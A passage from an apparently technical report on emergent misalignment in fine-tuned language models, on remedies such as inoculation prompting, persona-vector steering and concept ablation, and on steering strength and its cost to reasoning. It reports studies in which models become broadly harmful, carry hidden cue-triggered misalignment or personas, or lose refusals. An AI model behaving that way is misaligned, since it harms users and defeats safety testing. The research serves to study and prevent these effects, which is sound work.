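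Later replications are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs, and three others did so in one. Smaller models can also become misaligned. When Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on insecure code, 4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but training on bad medical, legal or security advice produced rates of 20 to 26%. Finding little misalignment with one dataset is therefore weak evidence that another is safe. Even harmless training can spread. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that training models to reason about mathematics or code can weaken their refusals.

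### Narrow and general solutions

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to give harmful answers about everything. Both behaviors fit the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to explain why training usually produces the general behavior. They produced the narrow one for comparison by adding a KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

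They then compared the two solutions for efficiency (how large a change to the weights each one needs) and stability. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the general solution needed a smaller change and was more stable. Training the narrow solution a little further without the penalty brought the general misalignment back.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in an activation is large for every request for advice, and the second number marks medical requests. A medical question has the activation (3, 1) and a cooking question has (3, 0). Training produces a vector w that adds w·h to the score for a harmful answer, where h is the activation, and the medical examples require that score to rise by 3.

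| | w | Length of w | Increase, medical question | Increase, cooking question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General solution | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Narrow solution | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If w starts at zero and training uses only the medical question, each step moves w along (3, 1), so w reaches the general solution. The narrow solution needs a vector more than three times as long and is easier to disturb. A random change a tenth as long as w could lower the medical increase from 3 to 2.7 for the general solution, and to about 2.05 for the narrow one. If training later resumes without a penalty, w again moves along (3, 1), and each further increase of 1 on the medical question adds 0.9 on the cooking question.

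Training finds the general solution here because the two activations are so similar. If the medical question were at (3, 3), the shortest w would be (0.5, 0.5), which raises the cooking score by only 1.5. The narrow solution would be (0, 1), only about 1.4 times as long. The easier it is to tell the regions apart by their activations, the less extra length the narrow solution needs.

### Testing the argument

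The example predicts that a change will spread most to prompts whose activations resemble those of the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* on 12 combinations of model and dataset, including newer models such as Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B. For 822 prompts from real chatbot users, they measured the distance between each prompt's activation in the original model and the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

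This is good evidence that the spread is predictable, but the correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable a single prompt is, because the researchers averaged scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The format of the training data also mattered. Medical advice rewritten as Python functions caused much less misalignment than the same advice in conversation, probably because the evaluation questions were conversational too.

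Other experiments suggest that the general change can be so small because a model may already have a direction for villainous characters, which fine-tuning only has to strengthen. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 62% from steering single features in four open models. The web documents most closely connected with those features included stories about villains.

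Different kinds of bad data may strengthen different directions. Li, Dai and colleagues found that in Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model while it ran lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Removing a direction may therefore reduce spillover after one training run and increase it after another.

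Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. At the last copy with no significant misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. The figure was at least 90% in five of the seven affected runs and 75% in the lowest. This timing doesn't quite fit the example, in which both scores rise together from the first step.

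Stopping early is therefore an easy precaution, but some misalignment may remain despite a finding of "no significant misalignment". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none combined an equal or lower training loss with better broad alignment. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, because a model can do well on a task while its training loss is still falling. But an engineer who needs the lowest loss may have to accept some spread or use another remedy.

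*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that some of the measured misalignment may come from surface properties of the data and the choice of evaluation. Narrow training still produced misalignment in its experiments, but they revealed no internal change that reliably predicted when the misalignment would begin. On balance, the evidence supports the claim that training favours changes that extend to similar prompts, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it favours one general trait of being harmful.

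### Mixing in examples from the forbidden region

The simplest remedy is to add examples that the general solution fits badly. In the invented example, a cooking question with a required increase of 0 rules out (0.9, 0.3) and leaves only (0, 3).

Kaczér and colleagues added 5% of ordinary instructions and answers to each of their four harmful datasets. They also tried choosing the examples that best distinguish an aligned model from misaligned ones, using the score

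s = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

The loss is the average −log probability of the answer's tokens, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered out the refusals.

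The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over the four datasets, with one training run each. The second column measures efficacy because the training was meant to teach the model to give harmful advice.

| | Intended behaviour in the trained domain (%) | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
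| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.7 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| 5% random examples | 35.5 | 2.2 | 18.5 |
| 5% random prompts, original model's answers | 36.6 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| 5% selected examples | 36.3 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 19.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The selected examples are the paper's preferred method because they nearly eliminated misalignment without reducing efficacy. They were much less successful at leaving the forbidden region unchanged, since about 13% of the answers to general questions were still incoherent, compared with 1% before training. The KL penalty kept coherence near its original level but roughly halved efficacy, because it applied to the training examples themselves.

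Adding 5% more data makes training take about 5% longer. Selecting the examples also requires running every candidate through each of a set of deliberately misaligned models, though the scored examples can be reused in many training runs. Researchers disagree about how well mixing works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the length of the evaluation prompts, which substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment.

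### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

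The likely explanation is that the instruction already makes the trait likely, so training has less to change. If the model gives an answer probability p, the loss −log p pushes up the answer's log-odds with strength 1 − p. That strength is 0.99 when the answer's probability is 0.01, but only 0.1 when an instruction raises the probability to 0.9.

Tan and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction matters. In models trained on insecure code, misalignment was reduced by both a general instruction ("You are a malicious, evil assistant") and a specific one about code with subtle errors. A placebo worded almost the same as the specific instruction, but with no mention of errors, did not reduce it. The general instruction also worked on models trained to cheat on tasks and on models trained to express unpopular tastes in art and music. All of these models still learned the narrow behaviour.

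The benefit varies a lot. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a fall from about 20% to 3% on GPT-4.1-mini. In the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, the average fell only from 18.8% to 11.5%, although efficacy hardly changed. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported reductions of 75 to 90% when training with reinforcement learning like that used for the company's products.

To use the method on syllogisms, an engineer could tell the model during training to ignore facts in every kind of question, in the hope that it would learn to judge arguments by form without also ignoring facts when asked what is true. This adds negligible computation, but the instruction has to make the model show the unwanted trait before training starts. The instruction can also suppress useful learning. In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish made the model worse at learning to write in capitals.

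### Preventative steering with persona vectors

Preventative steering replaces the instruction with a vector. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 together with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. To build one for "evil", the software runs the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, keeps the answers that show the requested character, and takes the difference between the two sets' mean activations. It adds this vector at one layer during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector supplies some of the shift towards evil that the weights would otherwise learn. Suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of 3 along the evil direction. If the vector supplies 2, the weights need to learn only 1. If the vector supplies 5, the weights have to learn −2, and removing the vector leaves a model pushed away from the trait, so too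 strong a vector can cause spillover of its own.

On the four harmful datasets, preventative steering reduced misalignment on general questions from 18.8% to 0.8%, the lowest average of any remedy tested, and incoherent answers from 18.1% to 4.1%. But it also reduced the intended behaviour from 35.7% to 22.8%. That behaviour was largely preserved on insecure code and fell sharply on the three kinds of bad advice, perhaps because giving bad advice depends more directly on the direction the vector supplied.

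Computing the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor for these models. But the method did badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With an evil vector at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts, and the vector distorts them, so few are good enough to learn from.

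For a reasoning shortcut, the vector would have to represent the unwanted general habit, such as ignoring facts. A vector for judging validity would also supply the skill that the training is supposed to teach.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It blocks training from using chosen directions. If the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 for an unwanted concept, the software replaces each activation at the selected layers by

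h' = h − QQᵀh

This method extends directional ablation to several directions but applies it only during training. Later layers cannot use the removed components, and the gradient passing back through the ablation has no component along those directions, so training must fit the examples some other way. Once the model is in use, its activations are no longer ablated.

The hard part is choosing the directions. One way to find candidates is to fine-tune the model once without protection, record how its activations change, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions of change. A sparse autoencoder can supply candidates instead. Someone then reads the texts that most strongly activate each candidate and decides whether it represents the unwanted concept. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge five candidates at each of three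 layers, and removed those it scored at least 70 out of 100.

Schreiber and Goldstein report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in its original tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Anyone using CAFT has to find and interpret directions again for each new model, and should probably do so for each new dataset, because a direction from insecure code worked badly on the medical model.

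In the logic case, the directions for validity and plausibility overlap, so removing the plausibility direction during training would also remove part of the signal for validity. An engineer could instead remove a direction that separates the spillover from the intended change, if one exists.

### Comparing the remedies

Riché and colleagues compared inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and a KL penalty on nine tasks. In each task, the training answers combined a wanted trait, such as writing in French, with an unwanted one, such as giving dangerous advice. They also tested their own method, the inoculation adapter. They first train a low-rank adapter on the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. Then they train a second adapter on the task with the first attached, and afterwards remove the first and use only the second.

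On average, the inoculation adapters best balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one, though the confidence intervals were too wide to show by how much. The adapters also worked where no instruction could bring out the unwanted trait, as with hate speech from a model that refused to produce it. Inoculation prompting failed to suppress the trait in that case. The KL penalty did worst, and CAFT also trailed on average.

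A KL penalty is still worth considering for regional control despite this ranking, because the tests rewarded methods for carrying the wanted trait over to new kinds of prompt. A KL penalty on general prompts discourages every change there, wanted or not, which is what a forbidden region requires. Riché and colleagues note that such penalties look strong when the goal is to keep a change narrow.

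### Remedies that hide the spread

A remedy may remove spillover from the usual test questions but leave it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

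They found the same pattern with insecure code. In the first three rows below, the cue is a system prompt that asks for the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it is a sentence that presents the question as material for a class.

| Training | Misaligned answers, no cue (%) | Misaligned answers, with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
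| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversation | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | near 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users request for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

The last row revises the conclusion about one of the original controls, which had seemed harmless because nobody had tested it with a cue. The third row qualifies a finding by Wang and colleagues that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment after training on insecure code. Later training did remove most of the effect. The average of 0.4% is about the limit in the example specification, but the misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions.

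Mixing taught the model to behave differently in two sets of contexts, as regional control requires, but the difference depended on fish or Python formatting instead of the tasks in the training data. A model trained on syllogisms could likewise learn to ignore facts whenever a prompt contains "all" or "therefore". This is another reason to include near-boundary pairs among the forbidden examples.

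Inoculation can create triggers that are harder to foresee. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when the test question used that format. They then inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100% when it was in the prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

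The problem was smaller when the model wrote its own training answers, and when the training answers included written reasoning. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When that prompt returned, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

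Inoculation adapters may avoid many of these triggers, because the adapter that carries the unwanted trait is removed after training. Riché and colleagues tested the basic version on three tasks, with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords, and found no new triggers. Versions in which the adapter's strength varied with the input kept more of the wanted trait but produced some triggers.

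Similarity in wording is only a rough guide to which prompts will bring a trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's activations just before it answered were a better predictor. The closer they were to the activations in the inoculated training context, the more often the trait returned. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests choosing forbidden examples by running a large pool of ordinary prompts through the trained model and adding those whose activations are closest to those of permitted prompts.

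## How strong to steer, and what it costs in reasoning

Steering harder brings out more of the intended behaviour, but past some point the model starts to get ordinary questions wrong and eventually writes nonsense. Theory explains the general shape of this trade-off, but the amount of damage varies so much between models, vectors and tasks that an engineer has to measure it.

### Two bounds on steering strength

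Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived one bound for the intended behaviour and another for unrelated questions. In their setting, the software adds vectors of length 1, multiplied by a strength α, at a range of layers. They score behaviour as the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one, so the score B runs from −1 to 1. If B₀ is the score without steering, then

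B ≥ tanh(kα + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is almost straight in the middle and flattens towards −1 and 1, and arctanh is its inverse. The guaranteed score therefore rises about linearly with strength until the behaviour is nearly complete, after which more strength adds little. The constant k depends on the model and on how cleanly the vector separates wanted from unwanted answers.

The second bound is a ceiling on the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly. If that chance is p without steering, then

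ceiling = p / [p + (1 − p) c (1 + s²/2)]

Here s, the scaled strength, is α times a constant for how much the vector disturbs unrelated answers, and c combines the bound's slack terms, whose ideal value is 1. With p = 0.9 and c = 1, the ceiling is 0.86 at a scaled strength of 1, 0.75 at 2 and 0.5 at 4.

The table compares the two bounds for a model that shows the wanted behaviour 25% of the time, with k = 1 and s = α/2. Both constants are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues found by fitting their formulas to two versions of Llama 2 13B.

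| Strength α | Scaled strength s | Wanted behaviour, at least (%) | Unrelated answers correct, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 71 | 89 |
| 2 | 1 | 95 | 86 |
| 4 | 2 | 99.9 | 75 |
| 8 | 4 | 100 | 50 |

Going from a strength of 2 to 4 adds 5 points of wanted behaviour and lowers the ceiling by 11.

The loss grows with the square of the strength because random disturbances partly cancel. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 90% and two wrong answers have 5% each, and steering raises one wrong answer's log-odds against the right one by x and lowers the other's by x. For small x, one wrong answer gains almost exactly what the other loses. The gain is slightly larger because eˣ rises above 1 by more than e⁻ˣ falls below it, so the wrong answers' combined odds against the right one are multiplied by about 1 + x²/2. At x = 1, the right answer's probability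 falls to 85%.

In practice, the ceiling is looser than the one in the table. Wolf and colleagues found that one of the slack terms was at most 0.5. With c = 0.5, the ceiling for the same question is 0.95 at zero strength, which is above the true value, and it stays above 0.9 until s reaches about 1.4. We also can't conclude from a ceiling that gentle steering reduces accuracy only slightly, since the true accuracy could be anywhere below it.

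The experiments suggest that gentle steering does little harm to reasoning. On MMLU questions about international law, medical genetics and computer science, the probability of the correct answer fell along a roughly parabolic curve as strength increased. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, peaked near zero strength and fell away in the same way. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of every behaviour score tested, with only moderate losses on the MMLU questions.

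### When the assumptions fail

The first bound assumes linear separability, which means that the shift steering causes at the last layer favours every wanted answer over every unwanted one by some minimum margin. A weaker version of the theorem tolerates some exceptions. The assumption is plausible for refusal, because most refusals start with the same few words. It is much less plausible for syllogisms, where the right answer is "valid" for some arguments and "invalid" for others. The vector in the syllogism sweep seemed to mainly favour "invalid". Such a vector satisfies the assumption on invalid arguments but violates it on valid ones, where stronger steering does more harm.

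The second bound assumes that steering affects answers to unrelated questions randomly. Wolf and colleagues checked this by steering with vectors for racism and harmfulness and recording the shifts in the ten most likely tokens on MMLU questions. The shifts roughly followed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to steering strength.

Questions near the boundary of the permitted region are related to those inside it, so the assumption that steering acts like a random disturbance can fail there. For a question about whether roses are flowers, a validity vector may push consistently towards the wrong answer. If it raises the wrong answer's log-odds by 0.1, the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 89.06%. A random disturbance of the same size would lower it only to 89.96% on average. The drop from the consistent push is about 20 times as large, and it grows in proportion to steering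 strength, even at very small strengths.

Both bounds also assume that the shift at the last layer grows in proportion to α, which is roughly true only at low strengths.

### Probabilities that rise and then fall

In a 2026 ICML paper, Taimeskhanov and colleagues calculated the exact effect of steering strength in a simplified model. Steering this model with strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. M(z) is the token's average log probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones.

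Suppose the only possible next words are "table", "happy" and "ecstatic", and the examples used to build a vector for joy give them M values of 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

| Strength | "table" (%) | "happy" (%) | "ecstatic" (%) | Either joyful word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 6.1 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 31.5 | 25.9 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 26.8 | 59.8 | 86.7 |
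| 4 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 83.7 | 97.5 |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises, peaks at a strength of about 2.25, and then falls because "ecstatic" gains faster. Most tokens follow this pattern. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, so very strong steering makes the model repeat a few words. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it, so there is a range of strengths where the concept is common and the wording is still varied.

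That range depends on the prompt. If "table" starts at 81% and "ecstatic" at 10%, "happy" peaks at a strength of about 1.05. The same strength can therefore be too weak for one prompt in the permitted region and too strong for another.

The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, where p is the probability the model gave each one. For small strengths,

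rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (average variance of M) × α²

The rise in loss has no term proportional to α because the simplified model has learned its training data perfectly. Its loss is at a minimum, so a small step in either direction raises it. Under this assumption, the rise equals the KL divergence between the original and steered outputs. Doubling a small steering strength should therefore quadruple the mean KL.

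The number of changed answers probably falls more slowly than the KL as steering strength decreases. If the number of changed answers follows the square-root rule that Almeida Felicio found for compressed models, halving the strength cuts the KL by three quarters but the changed answers only by half. Steering with almost no measurable loss of accuracy could therefore still exceed a limit on changed answers.

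The simplified model assumes that each concept is a separate set of words, each context involves one concept, and a single matrix turns the edited activation into word scores. A real transformer has more layers after the edit, and it rescales the activation before using it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, with this rescaling, a very strong vector makes the output independent of the prompt, so the cross-entropy levels off instead of rising without limit.

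They then steered eleven language models, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, towards twelve concepts. The rise and fall in token probabilities appeared across the models, though less clearly when steering at early layers. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero strength in every model. The presence of the concept in generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve. One exception arose because the language model used as a judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil.

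The rise in cross-entropy is an average over general text. Steering can still improve performance on a particular task, because no real model performs as well as it could on every task.

### Measured losses in knowledge and mathematics

Some of the clearest figures come from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They then clamped one of these features, holding its value at a fixed number for every prompt. The table gives percentages. The refusal rates come from a test called WildGuard, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

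| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Written safety instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the three benchmarks, so the lower scores come from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far too often. They also clamped a feature for Western philosophy, which could lower the scores even more than the refusal feature did, so the damage is not limited to safety features. One answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

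The GSM8K score fell by 12.5 points at a clamp value of 10 and by 46.9 points at 12, almost four times as much. If the drop had grown with the square of the clamp value, it would have been only 1.44 times as large at 12 as at 10. The quadratic rule describes gentle steering but can't predict the clamp value at which a model will collapse.

Steering sometimes reduces accuracy more on arithmetic than on recall. On Llama 3.1 8B, a clamp value of 2.5 lowered MMLU from 68% to 59% and GSM8K from 79% to 61%. One likely reason is that errors accumulate over the steps of a solution. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 82% of ten-step problems, but only 60% if steering lowers its accuracy per step to 95%.

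Steering can also reduce the general ability of larger models. Herbster and colleagues tested models including Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers. A constant vector lowered all three scores at the strength they had chosen for use, and the scores collapsed at higher strengths. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the damage that Stickland and colleagues observed at high strengths was in some cases roughly equivalent to halving pretraining compute.

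Other vectors do little measurable harm. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering two small models towards truthful answers changed their scores on a general benchmark only slightly. The benchmark was too short to detect a loss of a point or two, though.

### Reasoning models with long chains of thought

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A steering vector can cause errors at many points in that text, but the model can also correct them later on. It isn't clear in advance which effect is larger.

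The available results mostly come from steering the reasoning itself. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a vector that discourages reflection, the habit of stopping to recheck earlier steps. The vector raised the score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 60.8% to 78.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. An instruction to reflect less raised the score only to 67.2%. The average answer shrank from 1,547 words to 1,008.

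The gain may depend on the limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. An unsteered model that rechecks its work at length is more likely to run out of tokens before answering, so the advantage could shrink or vanish under a higher limit. Cutting reflection could also hurt on problems where the first attempt is usually wrong. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes an earlier method, ReBalance, that adjusts the steering vector as the model writes to avoid both too much and too little thinking.

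These experiments measure gains on the task that the vector was meant to improve. Someone who steers a different heuristic needs to know how much steering harms long-chain reasoning as a side effect, and this is still largely unknown. The closest evidence is Meek and colleagues' experiment on cheating, but it had too few runs to show whether steering the reasoning made the model worse at normal programming tasks.

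### Adapting the strength to the input

If the best strength varies with the prompt, the software can calculate one for each activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the largest strength, α, that keeps the steered activation within the range of activations from examples showing the wanted behaviour. It reduces the activations to their main directions of variation and measures a point's distance from the centre of the examples in units of their spread in each direction. The limit, ε, is the distance within which 95% of the examples fall. The squared distance is quadratic in α, so the quadratic formula gives the solution.

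Suppose the wanted examples are centred on (4, 0) with a spread of 1 in both directions, ε is 2, and the steering vector is (2, 0).

| Activation | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | (6, 0), on the far edge of the allowed circle |
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | (6, 0) |
| (7, 0) | −0.5 | (6, 0), pulled back into the circle |
| (0, 3) | 2 | (4, 3), the closest the line comes to the circle |

The method also skips layers where the steering vector is a poor classifier of the behaviour, with an F1 score below 0.7.

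Vogels and colleagues compared the adaptive method with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5 on open-ended answers from six models. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, and it is negative if steering makes the answers worse overall. Averaged over the models, the adaptive method scored 0.55, against 0.32 for a strength of 1 and 0.27 for 1.5. Its perplexity was slightly higher, at 4.7 compared with 4.3 and 4.6. A wider sweep might have found a better fixed strength, and they did not test abilities unrelated to the steering.

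In-Distribution Steering has a serious weakness for regional control. In the example, an activation at (−4, 0), even further from the wanted examples, gets a strength of 5. A forbidden prompt may look nothing like the wanted examples and would then get one of the strongest pushes, so the method needs a separate prompt gate.

### Preserving the length of the activation

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Length matters because each layer rescales the activation before using it. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 12), which has a length of 13, and the third number carries information about an unrelated subject. Adding (50, 0, 0) gives (53, 4, 12), which has a length of about 54. The third number is still 12, but after rescaling to length 1 it becomes 0.22, compared with 0.92 without the added vector.

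A rotation avoids this problem. *Angular Steering* (2025) chooses a plane that contains the behaviour's direction and rotates only the part of the activation in that plane. In the example, a quarter turn in the plane of the first two numbers gives (−4, 3, 12). The length is still 13 and the third number is unchanged.

The practical version of Angular Steering replaces the part of the activation in the plane with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle, rather than rotating that part by the angle. If the plane is the first two coordinates and the angle is zero, (3, 4, 12) and (0, 5, 12) both become (5, 0, 12), so the variation within the plane is lost. The formula as printed preserves length, as this example shows, although Dang and Ngo (2026) argue in *Selective Steering* that it does not. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026)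 gives the lost variation as the reason the method gained only 2.2 points on average when applied to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Dang and Ngo apply a true rotation by a fixed angle, only at layers where the average positive and negative activations lie on opposite sides of zero along the behaviour's direction. They steered models to stop refusing and then tested general ability on 100 questions per benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

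| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: unsteered | 85 | 88 | 93 | 70 |
| GSM8K: added vector | 64 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| GSM8K: Selective Steering | 88 | 88 | 94 | 69 |
| MMLU: unsteered | 66 | 61 | 64 | 54 |
| MMLU: added vector | 51 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| MMLU: Selective Steering | 66 | 61 | 65 | 54 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of rotation. On Gemma 2 2B, the added vector also failed to produce any of the intended behaviour, which suggests its strength was badly chosen. With 100 questions, a loss of several points could go unnoticed. Still, keeping all four models near their original scores while changing their behaviour is a good result.

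*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the concepts it tested were mainly encoded in an activation's direction. It recommends treating angle and length as separate settings. Neither setting determines which prompts are steered, and a fixed rotation acts on forbidden prompts too.

### Editing fewer components

A steering vector usually changes thousands of numbers, many of which have nothing to do with the intended behaviour. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried changing single numbers in one attention head, a small component of a layer, while Llama 2 7B answered yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model was 70.5% accurate. A leading method that steers whole heads raised accuracy to 73.7%, and changing just one number raised it to 74.5%. That number was the best of about 32 tried, so part of its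 lead may be luck. Changing other numbers in the same head lowered accuracy.

Their method, AUSteer, chooses at most 100 numbers across the whole model. For each number, it counts how often the value is higher in the positive example of a pair than in the negative one. It then scales the numbers that separate the pairs most consistently:

x' = (1 + αr)x if the value is usually higher in positive examples

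x' = (1 − αr)x if it is usually lower

Here r is the share of pairs that follow the pattern. At a strength of 1, the software multiplies a number by 1.9 if it is higher in 90% of pairs, and by 0.2 if it is lower in 80% of pairs.

On Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy on five tests of common sense and mathematics from 78.2% to 84.0%, while the best rival method reached 82.1%. Randomly choosing which numbers to scale gave 79.1%. AUSteer was set to improve these tasks, so the gains show better targeting but not whether it does less damage to other tasks. Scaling could suit regional control because a number that is zero on forbidden prompts stays zero, but an engineer would have to check that the chosen numbers are close to zero on those prompts.

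### What a gate does to the cost

A gate reduces the average loss by steering fewer inputs. If steering costs L points of accuracy on the inputs it affects, and the gate opens on a share q of all inputs, then

average loss = q × L

On a service where 1% of requests are permitted, the gate from the earlier example opens on 90% of permitted requests and 2% of forbidden ones, or 2.9% of all requests. If steering lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, as clamping the refusal feature at 10 did on GSM8K, the average loss is only 0.36 points over all requests and 0.25 points on forbidden ones, but about 11 points (0.9 × 12.5) on permitted ones.

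An average over all traffic can therefore lead an engineer to steer much too hard. If the loss grows with the square of the strength, steering through this gate at almost six times the strength would give the same average loss as steering everything, but the loss on each steered input would be about 35 times as large. A benchmark run with the gate in place also understates the loss on steered inputs, because the gate stays shut on most of the questions. To measure that loss, the engineer has to hold the gate open and test tasks that permitted users need, such as explaining the flaw in a long argument.

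The calculation also assumes that the gate stays shut on ordinary inputs. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B for honesty, one of the token gates they tested lowered the model's general ability because activations from ordinary prompts lay below or close to the gate's threshold.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the steering strength at which the model breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that produces the most of the wanted concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The following procedure extends their rule to cover both permitted and forbidden regions.

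1. Divide the prompts from each region into three sets: one for building the vector and gate, one for tuning the strength and one for the final test. Fix the thresholds in the specification first.
2. On the tuning set, raise the strength in large steps until the output breaks down. Signs include the same few words appearing whatever the prompt, heavy repetition and a sudden jump in perplexity. This strength is the upper end of the search.
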